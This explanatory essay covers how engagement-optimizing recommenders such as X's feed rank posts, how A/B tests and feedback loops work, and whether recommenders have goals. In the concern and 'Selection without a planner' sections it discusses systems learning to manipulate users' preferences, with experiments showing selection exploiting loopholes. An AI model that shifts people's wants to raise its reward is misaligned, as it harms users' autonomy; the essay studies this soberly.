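# Engagement-Optimizing Recommender Systems and AI Influence over Human Behavior

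## How an engagement-optimizing recommender works

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects and orders items for a particular person, such as the posts in a Facebook feed, the next video on TikTok or YouTube, the films on a Netflix home page, or the products Amazon suggests. Amazon launched the first widely known one in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media companies adopted recommenders only in the 2010s and have since rebuilt much of their business around them. One reason is that feeds hold more posts than users can get through. In 2016, before Instagram began to rank its feed, users missed 70% of the posts in it.

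Most social media recommenders optimize for engagement, meaning recorded behavior such as clicks, watch time, likes, shares and return visits. Critics argue that these systems also gain influence over what people pay attention to and come to want, while sceptics think that influence is small. Both positions rest on claims about how recommenders work. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that outsiders can understand how they work quite well, and that the big platforms' recommenders are far more alike than different.

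The recommender of the social network X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest to follow in detail. In August 2026, X published its ranking code and the weights it gives to different signals, according to a TechCrunch report that Slashdot excerpted under the title *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Nobody outside X can confirm that its servers run exactly this code, as several Slashdot readers pointed out.

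### One request for a feed

When someone opens For You, X's default feed, the server looks up what they have recently liked, replied to and shared, and whom they follow. It cannot run its best model on every post on the network in the time a person will wait, so the first stage, retrieval, discards nearly all posts. *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, from the newsletter codepointer, reports that this stage narrows millions of posts to thousands.

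X's documentation (2026) gives two main sources for these candidates. One is a store of recent posts from accounts the person follows, and the other is a search across everything else using two neural networks. One network turns the person's history into a list of numbers (an embedding), the other does the same for each post, and the system keeps the posts whose lists best match the person's. To measure the match, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. This method is fast but crude, which is acceptable because a better model will examine the remaining posts. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts from blocked authors, and posts containing muted words.

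The ranking model then predicts how a person will respond to each candidate item. X's ranking model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and X adapted it from the language model Grok-1. It takes in the person's history and a candidate post, and estimates how likely the person is to like the post, reply, repost it or linger on it, and also how likely they are to tap "not interested", mute or block the author, or report the post. X's documentation from May 2026 lists fifteen such responses. Two people who used AI to examine later releases counted more: about sixty in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, and 31 in Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread from about the start of December.

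In Narayanan's summary, a recommender predicts how a person will engage with a post from how similar people engaged with similar posts. It judges similarity mostly from behavior, because behavioral data is so plentiful. He estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of over half a million videos. Engineers used to rely more on their own judgment. EdgeRank, Facebook's 2010 formula, included their guesses about which types of post people find engaging, such as photos over text. X now says it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature".

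Predictions about any one person remain poor despite all the data. On most platforms, people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts the system recommends, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. Narayanan thinks recommenders are powerful in the aggregate because they are good at finding posts that many people will respond to and the small audience that suits a niche post.

X's code then combines the probabilities into a score, sorts the posts, keeps the top 50 and shows 35. It keeps 15 extra because a final check may remove some posts as spam or violence. Instagram's Explore page works in much the same way. Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) describes choosing from billions of items in four stages: retrieval, two rounds of ranking and a final re-ordering. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) reports that Instagram as a whole runs on more than 1,000 machine-learning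 models, rather than a single algorithm.

### The value model

A list of probabilities does not put posts in order. For that a platform needs a value model, a formula that combines the predicted responses into one score:

score = Σ (weight of response *i* × predicted probability of response *i*)

The ranking model learns the probabilities from data. The weights are another matter, because people at the company choose them.

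The newest weights for X are in Mick's thread. A like has a weight of 0.708, copying a post's link has a weight of 20, and "not interested" has a weight of −55.72. The following example compares two posts using invented probabilities, which are high given the engagement rates above. Post A is a provocative clip that some people forward and others don't want to see. Post B is a recipe.

| Response | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
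|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.708 | 0.04 | 0.0283 | 0.10 | 0.0708 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.02 | 0.4000 | 0.01 | 0.2000 |
| Not interested | −55.72 | 0.005 | −0.2786 | 0.002 | −0.1114 |
| **Score** | | | **0.1497** | | **0.1594** |

The recipe wins, narrowly. Now put back the weight that "not interested" had in August, −43.2, and leave everything else alone. The clip scores 0.2123, the recipe 0.1844, and the clip comes first. The posts, the person and the predictions are all the same as before. X moved this weight four times between August and December, each time making it more negative. (It also raised the weight of a like, which stood at 0.5 in the August table that Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) reproduces. The example holds that one fixed.)

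*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply a prediction about one viewer, and that no count of past likes or reports enters the sum. People were therefore wrong to conclude, after the August release, that one report (weighted −234) cancels 468 likes (weighted 0.5 each). Rare responses also need large weights to have a noticeable effect on the score. A one-in-10,000 chance of a report subtracts 0.0234 points from a post's score, slightly less than the 0.025 points that a 5% chance of a like added under the August weights.

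Facebook's history suggests that the weight a recommender gives to each kind of engagement can greatly affect which posts people see. In 2018 the company began to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions", with the stated aim of showing people more from friends and family, and counted a reshare 30 times as much as a like. In 2019 it realized that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. It cut the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020 but kept the weight for comments high. Narayanan suspects that this favored divisive posts because they draw comments, but he adds that nobody can be sure without more internal documents.

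The system can still change the order of posts after computing the sum. In X's August code, posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5%, a third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. The code can also lift one little-seen post from a small account to around fifteenth place, so that the system can collect data on how people respond to it. Another step spreads out similar posts, and ad placement may change the order again.

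### Why platforms use engagement

A company may want advertising revenue, satisfied users, and perhaps a healthier public debate. Nobody can trace such distant results to a single post, so these goals don't help software choose which post to show someone at a given moment. Recommenders therefore optimize for engagement, which Narayanan defines as any score that depends only on the user's moment-to-moment actions. These actions provide almost immediate feedback on every post in the feed. Engagement is also a proxy for revenue, because engaged users are more likely to return and see ads.

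YouTube researchers explained in 2016 that they trained their model on what people watched, rather than on thumbs-up clicks or surveys, because they had orders of magnitude more data on watching. Platforms also use surveys and user controls, but most of the training signal comes from behavior.

The platform still has to choose which behavior to count. Until 2012, YouTube optimized for the rate at which people clicked on videos, which led creators to use clickbait thumbnails. It then switched to expected watch time, so a click followed by a quick exit counted for little. When Twitter first published its formula in 2023, it apparently had no term for merely pausing on a post. Narayanan welcomed this in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023), because people pause on trash they would never share. The August 2026 weights do include such a term, at 0.004 points per predicted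 second, so 125 seconds add as much to a post's score as a like predicted with certainty.

### A/B tests and how to read them

A company can't tell from the formula alone whether a new weight or a bigger model will raise engagement, so it runs an A/B test. It randomly assigns some users to the new version, keeps a control group on the old one, and compares the two groups on measures such as how many people open the app on a given day. Changes to a recommender normally have to pass this test, and a change that looks good on other grounds can fail it. Facebook once built a model to demote posts that users had rated "bad for the world". The first version worked, but people opened the app less often, so the company deployed a weaker one.

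A company may report a test result as an absolute difference or a relative lift, so it helps to check which one it is quoting. If 60.00% of the control group and 60.06% of the test group open the app on a given day, the absolute difference is 0.06 percentage points, or 6 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The relative lift is that difference divided by the control group's rate: 0.06 / 60 = 0.1%. On a platform with a billion users, 6 basis points means 600,000 more people opening the app each day.

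Detecting a difference as small as 6 basis points from a single day's count takes about 12 million people in each group. With that many people, the difference is three times the standard error, which is the typical size of a difference that arises by chance. Large platforms have enough users to run such a test, but university researchers do not.

Researchers outside the companies more often report effects in standard deviations (s.d.), because an outcome such as political hostility has no natural unit. A standard deviation is the typical spread of an outcome across people. If people spend an average of 50 minutes a day on an app, with an s.d. of 40 minutes, a change that adds two minutes is a lift of 4% and an effect of 0.05 s.d. If the outcome follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.05 s.d. would move a person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd, and 0.2 s.d. would move them to the 58th. By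 the three-standard-error rule, an experiment needs about 7,200 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.05 s.d., so a null result from a smaller study may only mean that the effect was too small to detect.

A/B tests can also miss long-term and society-wide effects. Most run for much less than six months, and a change's effect can reverse over a longer period. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. The tests also assume that each user's behavior is independent of everyone else's. If a change worsens public debate across a whole country, it affects the control group too, so the test may show no difference however large the damage.

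### The feedback loop

The platform logs what it showed and what each person did, and those records become training data for the next model. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, a description the company updated in June 2026, notes that the models and their input signals change frequently as the system learns. Unlike weather forecasts, a recommender's predictions affect the data it later learns from, because people can click only on what they see.

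People pay more attention to the top of a feed, so a click on the first post is weaker evidence of interest than a click on the sixth, and engineers have to correct for that. A post that nobody sees provides no evidence of interest, so X reserves a place for posts that few people have seen.

The loop can also turn a momentary reaction into a pattern. 404 Media, in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, describes a user who sees a press release from a politician they dislike and argues in the replies. The system counts the reply as engagement and sends more posts of the same kind. Nobody can tell from the log whether the user wanted those posts, unless the user also taps "not interested".

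Small differences in engagement compound. Narayanan writes that if one of a creator's posts is 10% more engaging than another, it may end up with a hundred times the reach. Creators then make more of whatever spreads, so ranking affects which posts get made as well as the order they appear in. Platforms respond to creators in turn. In November 2026, X added labels for posts written to draw replies. X says it does not count predicted replies when it ranks a post with that label, though Mick could not confirm from the public code that the penalty was live.

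Because of this feedback, nobody can work out a post's reach from its score. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan pointed out that their reach might have less than doubled or more than quadrupled, depending on the user and the post, and that only Twitter could know, if it had run an A/B test.

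## The argument for concern, and in what sense a recommender has a goal

Critics and sceptics agree that companies train and test most social media recommenders to raise engagement. They disagree about what follows. The case for concern joins claims about software, business and psychology, and its authors do not all accept every part of it. Written out as premises, it runs like this:

1. Recommenders pursue a goal, namely engagement.
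2. They mediate more human attention than any other kind of AI.
3. They get better at raising engagement as companies give them more data and compute.
4. Companies increasingly optimize them over long horizons, such as weeks of return visits rather than the next click.
5. Optimization over long horizons can reward changing what people like or want.
6. The effects on people are substantial.
7. Engagement departs from what people want, so a recommender that raises it is not simply doing them a service.
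8. AI-generated content widens the reach of recommenders, which until now could only choose among things that people had made.
9. Researchers and lawmakers overlook most of this.

If all nine hold, engagement-optimizing recommenders are an underrated form of AI influence over what people attend to and come to want.

The premises can fail separately, and some failures weaken the argument more than others. Without the claims about long horizons and changed preferences, a weaker argument about attention remains, because an app can take up someone's evening without altering their tastes. A recommender could also make people angrier as a by-product of ranking by clicks, even if nothing in its training rewarded anger. Training might also reward changing people but achieve little, because people are hard to change. If engagement matched what people want on reflection, most of the worry would go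 away, however powerful the system.

### Who has made the argument

In AI research, alignment means making a system's behavior match the values of the people it serves. Much writing on alignment concerns future machines, but the mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang argued in *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment* (2018) that the global influence of large recommenders had already made the problem urgent. His example was the automated moderation of hate speech, where people's preferences diverge. Hoang later co-founded a project to build a remedy. *Tournesol* (2021) describes its platform, on which volunteers compare videos and judge which are more reliable, more important, or more deserving of wide recommendation, in the hope that recommenders could learn from these judgments instead of from clicks.

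In 2019, Vendrov and Nixon made the case for concern in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where people debate how to do the most good. They described the effort to raise clicks and time spent as "one of the most powerful optimization processes in the world", with thousands of engineers and a significant fraction of global computing power behind it. They guessed that better alignment would make the time people spend on recommenders 1% better, and from this they estimated the present loss at about a million years of healthy life annually. Vendrov had "very low confidence" that the numbers meant anything. Their main argument, though, was that whatever researchers learned from aligning recommenders would help them align more capable AI later. In October 2021, after a critical comment, they added a note conceding that the evidence for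 concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative".

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the bolder claim that a content-selection algorithm learns to modify the user's mind in order to maximize its own reward. A forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing...*, quotes a passage making this claim from his book *Human Compatible*. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), he told a US Senate subcommittee that recommenders have more power over what people take in than any dictator in history. He argued that they raise clicks by making people more predictable, and that this pushes people toward extremes, since people with extreme views are easier to predict. He cited theory and simulations for the first step and common sense for the second. He said the companies' secrecy kept outsiders from running the large experiments that would test these ideas.

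According to the forum post, a sophisticated enough system would behave as Russell describes, but probably no current system does. Changing people is hard, and any gain from it would probably be lost in the noise or be tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. The post also distinguishes preferences from information. A recommender that introduces someone to a new YouTube channel makes their next clicks easier to predict, even though their preferences may not have changed.

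Jonathan Stray and his co-authors treat the matter as a design problem, so they need no claim about manipulation. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) collected cases in which companies had changed a recommender to serve a value other than engagement. The companies usually named a problem such as clickbait, trained a model to detect it from examples that people had labeled, and used the model to adjust the feed. Stray and colleagues object that this is reactive, and that fixing one problem can create another. For example, optimizing for time in the app instead of clicks may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. They also call the evidence that recommenders create "filter bubbles" weak. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), which Stray wrote with specialists in law, psychology, journalism and other fields, extends the work beyond social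 media to personalized selection in general.

More recent writers have taken up single parts of the argument. In *Recommender Alignment for Lock-In*, Lamerton worries that harmful ideas could become permanent, because an ideology could escape criticism for a very long time if feeds mostly show people what they agree with. Lamerton, too, admits that the evidence linking recommenders to polarization is inconclusive. Griffith's *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations* responds to a proposal by the research group Forethought for recommenders that optimize "long-term user endorsement". Griffith thinks the obstacle is economic, arguing that companies lose revenue by serving users better and have chosen the revenue. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study in which X's feed wrongly treated outrage as a sign of interest, and Bojic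 (2024), in *AI alignment*, concludes that scientists have largely neglected the social impact of recommenders.

Stray's version of the argument requires only that engagement is a poor stand-in for what people value. Russell's depends much more on the premise that recommenders have goals, because it requires a system that learns to change people.

### A test for goals

That premise is easy to assume without noticing. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, says in a summary of work by Russell and his colleagues that certain recommenders "try to manipulate" people's preferences. This wording raises the question of whether anything in a recommender tries to do anything.

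*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a system is an agent if it would adapt its behavior when its actions affected the world in a different way. This test requires no view about minds. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit is an agent, because it would set another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that fits a pipe may block the water perfectly, but it is not an agent because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

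Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, 0.30. Now swap the two cheese probabilities. A mouse that has learned about the swap will choose left. An experimenter who sees this can infer that the mouse is making a decision, and that the decision has something to do with cheese. The swap has to last long enough for the mouse to find out about it. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has set off, reveals nothing.

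The experimenter could instead change the reward, giving the mouse food for reaching the left-hand square and nothing for reaching the cheese. A system is goal-directed in this sense if it produces its outputs because they bring about some result, and would produce different outputs if a different result were rewarded.

Whether a system passes the test depends on where one draws its boundary. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still turn the heater on whenever the room gets cold, so the thermostat alone fails the test. The thermostat together with its designers passes, because designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The learned behavior is frozen once training stops and will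 generally fail the test, while the training process passes. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

### Where the goal is

There are at least three places to look for a goal in a recommender: the ranking model, the whole serving system, and the company's cycle of training, testing and launching.

Engineers train the ranking model to predict people's responses accurately, so correctly predicting that someone will ignore a post is as good as correctly predicting a like. If X decided to reward only what people say in surveys, the trained model would still produce the same probabilities, so it fails the test. The process that trains the model passes, but its goal is accuracy rather than engagement.

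The serving system is everything that runs when someone opens the app, including retrieval, the filters, the ranking model and the value model. It comes closer to having a goal, because it chooses the posts with the highest expected engagement according to its formula. It also takes in the person's latest likes and replies at each request, but a thermostat likewise takes in the latest temperature. If provocative clips began to drive people off the app for good a month after they watched them, the system would go on showing the clips until somebody retrained the model or changed the weights. Kenton and colleagues also mention looser definitions, such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett's, which requires only that describing something as trying to optimize an objective helps us understand it. The serving system qualifies on that definition, and its objective would be a high score for the next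 screen of posts.

The company's cycle easily passes the stricter test. When YouTube switched from rewarding clicks to rewarding watch time, its training produced a different system. If Facebook had rewarded users' ratings instead of app opens, it would presumably have launched its first and stronger model for demoting posts "bad for the world."

Stray and colleagues point out that a company can apply a metric in training, when deciding what to launch, or when serving posts. Launch decisions are the hardest for outsiders to see. A value model might contain no term for return visits, but if managers keep only the changes that raise return visits, the recommender will gradually get better at producing them, and nobody could discover that goal by reading the published weights.

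So the first premise is true of the company's cycle, which includes engineers and executives, but reading it this way weakens the argument. A firm that sets prices passes the same test without any AI, and so does a supermarket that tries several shelf layouts and keeps the one that sells most. If the goal is really the company's, having it does not make a recommender a special kind of influence. The amount of selection that software adds could make it special, because the software chooses separately for each person, from millions of items, many times a day.

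The goal also includes only effects that the company measures. If a new version changed people in a way that raised engagement only after two years, the A/B test would normally end long before then, so the later increase would not help that version get launched.

### Selection without a planner

People who worry about AI with goals often have in mind a system that plans, predicting where its actions will lead and choosing a sequence that reaches its goal. A ranking model of the kind X uses does not plan. It scores the posts available to it without calculating whether today's post will make someone easier to engage next month. On this view, the platforms have not built the algorithm Russell describes, which learns to modify minds.

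Selection can produce results without foresight, as natural selection produced wings. Suppose a company tests two versions of its feed, and one brings people back more often because it makes them fonder of arguing. The company can launch that version without anyone there knowing why it did better, and without the ranking model representing the effect.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this idea in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. In their simplest experiment, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each of which averages zero. Its penalty is the squared error, so it should normally predict zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Doing this adds about 0.25 to the expected penalty now and removes the first number's variance from the next round's penalty, so it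 lowers the total penalty over the two rounds whenever that variance is above 0.25. Programs that learned in the ordinary way, from each round's error, almost never did this.

The experimenters then added an outer loop. They trained a population of these programs and at intervals replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth, making small random changes to the copies' settings. Large populations now often used the loophole, although each program still learned only from its immediate error. A program that drifted above 0.5 had an easier task from then on, so it scored well and the outer loop copied it. More frequent copying made use of the loophole more common.

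A second experiment used a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but a program that always defects averages −0.5 points per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Programs trained only on the current round's reward should defect, but with an outer loop they often cooperated. Q-learning, a standard learning method, settled into cooperation in three of five runs even without an outer loop, so deliberately short-sighted training does not guarantee short-sighted behavior.

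Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender, with 20 programs competing on how accurately they predicted clicks. The outer loop made them accurate sooner. It also made the simulated readers' interests drift faster and further, though only among programs that were right more than 60% of the time. The researchers had built this drift into the simulation by making every article shown raise interest in its topic. The result is evidence that selection will exploit such an effect if it exists, but not evidence about how real readers respond.

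Like the outer loop, A/B testing rewards measured results regardless of what caused them, but it is probably a weaker force. Engineers design the versions being tested, so selection can act only on differences that somebody built. Also, each simulated program kept its own readers and benefited from whatever it had done to them, whereas a platform that randomly reassigns users for each new test breaks that link. Krueger and colleagues tried something similar, moving programs between environments to stop them from benefiting from their own earlier actions. This largely worked in the two simple experiments but failed in the news simulation.

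The objection about planning is weaker where a company uses reinforcement learning to train a recommender on later outcomes. A reply to the forum post about Russell notes that Facebook has experimented with this for notifications. Even there, the system may only repeat what worked before, which falls short of planning.

### Optimization power in bits

If recommenders stand out for the amount of selection they perform, it would help to have a unit for it. Optimization power is how far a system can push an outcome from where it would otherwise have been. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a way to quantify it in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Rank all the possible outcomes by the system's own standard, count those at least as good as the one it achieved, and divide by the total. The smaller the fraction, the smaller the target the system has hit. Taking a logarithm turns the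 fraction into bits:

bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)

A recommender that picks the best of 1,000 posts performs about 10 bits of selection, where each bit halves the pool. Picking the best of 10 million posts takes about 23 bits. The bits from successive stages add up, so if retrieval narrows 10 million posts to 1,000, it supplies about 13 bits, and ranking supplies the other 10.

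By the same count, the company's choice between two versions in an A/B test supplies one bit of selection, far less than the 23 bits the serving system uses to fill one place in one feed. But the company's choice applies to every feed from then on.

The 23-bit figure comes from ranking posts by the recommender's own score, which only predicts how a person will respond, so the effect on the real response can be smaller than the figure suggests. If scores follow a bell curve, the top post in 1,000 scores about 3.1 standard deviations above average, and the top post in 10 million about 5.2. Choosing from ten thousand times as many posts therefore raises the top score's distance above average by only two thirds. If the correlation between the score and the person's real response is 0.3, the real response to those two posts will average about 0.9 and 1.6 standard deviations above average.

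Another problem, raised by commenters on *Measuring Optimization Power*, is that the number of bits depends on the size of the pool. If a platform doubled its pool by adding posts that nobody would ever want to see, its recommender would gain one bit, even though the feed would be exactly the same.

The larger difficulty is that these bits measure selection over posts, while the argument for concern is about people. To measure influence on a person, the outcomes have to be things the person might do. Suppose, using invented rates, that someone would respond to one in 1,000 random posts but responds to one in 100 recommended posts. Each response had a 1-in-1,000 chance without the recommender, so it counts as 10 bits. The other 99 recommended posts count as zero, so the average is 0.1 bits per post, compared with the 23 bits a system can apply to choosing the post.

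One commenter compared how much skill matters in different games. It counts for everything in chess, a little in blackjack and nothing in fair roulette, where no amount of intelligence can control where the ball lands. Skill at influencing people's responses to posts matters to a degree somewhere in between, and having more posts to choose from does not make people easier to steer.

A small number of bits can still have a large effect. Another commenter imagined an AI whose only aim is to stop a coin from landing heads. It could vaporize the coin and would still have applied no more than about one bit. Moving an undecided voter from one of two candidates to the other also takes one bit, and enough of these changes decide an election. A tenth of a bit per post might add up over years of scrolling or might cancel out, and we can only find out which from evidence about people.

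Russell's comparison with dictators is most convincing when applied to exposure. A recommender largely determines which posts reach someone's screen, at least until they scroll past, search for something else or close the app. What they do next and come to want also depends on them. Narayanan similarly argues in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the troubles of social media come from algorithms and human nature together, though people blame one or the other. His examples include US politicians, who learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. The politicians chose to pursue the attention that recommenders supplied.

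## How much human attention recommenders and conversational AI mediate

The second premise in the argument for concern is that recommenders mediate more human attention than any other kind of AI. The most plausible rival is conversational AI, meaning chatbots and assistants that answer in dialogue, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. For a feed, the hours of attention that a recommender mediates each day are

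hours = daily users × average minutes per user ÷ 60 × share of that time spent on items a recommender chose

Companies often announce the number of users. They seldom disclose the minutes, and almost never the share.

### Counting users

In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg reported that Instagram had reached 2 billion daily users and that Facebook had more than 2 billion. For every half hour a day that the average Instagram user spends on the app, its users together spend a billion hours.

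Zuckerberg also gave a larger number, 3.6 billion people using at least one Meta app each day. *Meta adds users and revenue as AI costs climb* (Hutchinson, 2026) explains that this count covers WhatsApp and Messenger as well as Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The number is easy to misuse because it includes people who only text their family on WhatsApp and never see a ranked feed.

*인스타그램, 총 사용시간서 카카오톡 첫 추월…두 달 연속 우위* (변, 2026) reports that in August 2026 South Koreans spent an estimated 538 million hours on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app, nearly as much as the 567 million they spent on Instagram. They spent an estimated 2.3 billion hours on YouTube. Averaged over about 52 million residents, that is 86 minutes a day on YouTube and 21 on Instagram.

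OpenAI counts ChatGPT's users by the week. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product, put the number at 1.2 billion in November 2026. A person who asks ChatGPT one question every Sunday counts as a full weekly user but adds only one-seventh of a user to the average daily count. Comparing the 1.2 billion with Instagram's 2 billion daily users would therefore make the two look much closer than they are.

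### Hours a day

Sensor Tower's *State of Mobile 2026*, the best single source for feeds, estimates that people spent nearly 2.5 trillion hours on social media apps in 2025, or about 6.8 billion hours a day. That is more than 90 minutes a day for the average mobile user. The estimate draws on a large panel of phones and counts YouTube as social media, but not messaging apps.

People spend only part of that time on recommended items. They also post, search, read comments, send private messages, and open the pages of people they follow. In 2018 YouTube's product chief, Neal Mohan, said that recommendations drove more than 70% of watch time there. That figure is old and covers only one company, so the estimate below uses a low share of 50% and a high share of 90%.

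China is the largest gap in the data. Sensor Tower's total leaves out Android phones there, so it misses most use of Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app. Douyin's owner, ByteDance, reported that the app had more than 600 million daily users in 2020. If 600 million people each spend 100 minutes a day on it, which is a guess, they add a billion hours a day. The high estimate includes these hours and assumes that feeds elsewhere grew another 5% in 2026, as they did in 2025.

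For conversational AI, Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* projected 36 billion hours in generative AI apps during the first half of 2026, or about 0.2 billion hours a day. This serves as the low estimate. The high one makes three additions:

- It assumes that use kept growing until December at the rate of the previous year, when it slightly more than doubled.
- It adds use in web browsers. Graphite's *Five Percent*, from a marketing firm, puts 83% of AI use in mobile apps, so the app hours need dividing by 0.83.
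- It adds the 250 million users in China whom DataReportal's *Digital 2026* mentions, at seven minutes a day each.

| Billions of person-hours a day | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Social media apps, including YouTube | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| Douyin on Chinese Android phones | not counted | 1.0 |
| Share of time on recommended items | 50% | 90% |
| **Recommended items in feeds** | **3.4** | **7.3** |
| Generative AI apps (high estimate adds browsers) | 0.20 | 0.39 |
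| AI users in China | not counted | 0.03 |
| **Conversational AI** | **0.20** | **0.42** |

On these numbers, the ratio of hours spent on feeds to hours spent with AI is between about 8 to 1 (3.4 to 0.42) and about 37 to 1 (7.3 to 0.20). For a middle estimate, applying YouTube's 70% to the 7.1 billion hours spent in social media apps gives about 5 billion hours for feeds, or 16 times the 0.31 billion hours at the midpoint of the AI range.

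The total of 0.2 billion hours a day for AI matches the figures for individual apps reasonably well. Sensor Tower puts ChatGPT at about 215 minutes per user per month, or seven minutes a day, and Gemini at 100 minutes a month. According to ZDNet Korea's *역대 최단 10억명 챗GPT, 1년 만에 점유율 절반 흔들렸다* (2026), ChatGPT's app has reached a billion users, which makes 119 million hours a day. Gemini's app would add 50 million hours a day if it has about 900 million monthly users, but the only source for that count is Scrunch, a company that sells marketing software. Together the two apps account for 0.17 billion hours a day. Claude's users average 120 minutes a month, so every 100 million of them would add only about 7 million hours a day.

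The number of messages also provides a rough check on the time estimate. TechRadar's *Google should be worried* reported 2.5 billion ChatGPT prompts a day in mid-2025. At that time, people spent about 95 million hours a day on generative AI apps. Even if all of that time had gone to ChatGPT, it would average 2.3 minutes per prompt, a plausible time for typing a question and reading the answer.

The share of time spent on recommended items is the weakest input, because raising it from 50% to 90% nearly doubles the feed total. That total also leaves out YouTube on televisions, feeds opened in a browser, and recommendations on Netflix, Spotify and Amazon. The AI total leaves out assistants inside other products, such as Meta AI, which people use most within WhatsApp. Meta said in July that Meta AI's daily users had risen 60% since it rebuilt the assistant, but didn't say how many there were.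 The AI total also omits Google's AI summaries, which DataReportal says reach over 2 billion people a month, though most people probably read one in seconds.

The ratio is more trustworthy than the totals, partly because a single firm, Sensor Tower, supplies the main figure for both recommenders and conversational AI. If its panel overrepresents heavy phone users, both totals are too high, but the ratio may change little. No plausible correction would put conversational AI ahead, so the second premise is true for now, by a wide margin.

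### How fast the gap is closing

Time in AI assistants grew 426% in 2025, compared with 5% for social media apps, but from a far smaller base. EMARKETER's *GenAI was 2025's fastest-rising app category* calculates from Sensor Tower's data that social media added 108 billion hours that year and generative AI added 30.3 billion, so the gap in total hours widened.

The ratio has gone on falling. Greider (2026), in *Why AI Leaders Are So Focused On Image Generation*, gives Sensor Tower's total for AI apps in 2025 as just over 48 billion hours, which makes the ratio of social media time to AI time about 52 to 1. In the first half of 2026 it was about 36 to 1, if social media kept growing at 5%. (These ratios are higher than the 16 above because they use all the time in social media apps and only the AI use that happens in apps.)

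How long feeds keep their lead over conversational AI depends on which estimate of AI's growth is right. Time spent with AI in the first half of 2026 was projected to be 2.1 times the total for the first half of 2025. If AI time kept doubling every year while feed time grew 5% a year, a 16-to-1 lead would disappear in about four years.

But most of that doubling seems to have happened in 2025. Subtracting the 17.2 billion hours for the first half of the year from Sensor Tower's full-year total of 48 billion leaves about 31 billion for the second half. The projected 36 billion for early 2026 is only 17% more. At that pace, feeds would stay ahead for ten or eleven years. The two totals may not cover the same set of apps, so part of the slowdown could come from a difference in what was counted.

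More recent user counts suggest that growth has sped up again. According to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and more than 1.2 billion by November. Fry said that 200 million of those had joined in the previous two months. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that existing users also use it more often over time.

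Time spent on Instagram also grew by double digits in the year to mid-2026, and Meta credits most of this to better recommendations. There is no sign so far, at least in worldwide totals, that assistants are taking time from social media.

### What an hour of dialogue can do

The number of hours people spend with a system is a good measure of its influence over their attention, but a much poorer measure of its influence over their beliefs and choices, which depends heavily on what happens during those hours.

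People usually come to an assistant with a task. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, examined data that OpenAI publishes as a successor to its 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT*. A language model sorts a million requests a month by topic. In September 2026, practical guidance, such as tutoring, how-to advice and health questions, made up 28.1% of requests. Writing made up 21.4%, images and other media 8.8%, and programming, mathematics and data analysis 4.6%. About a third of requests were for work, down from just over half in July 2024. The sample excludes business accounts, so it understates the share for work.

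Using ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet probably does not change a person's politics. But people who ask it whether to take a job or stop a medication may follow its advice, and a feed seldom influences a decision so directly. As use shifts from work toward personal advice, the average hour of conversation may influence people more.

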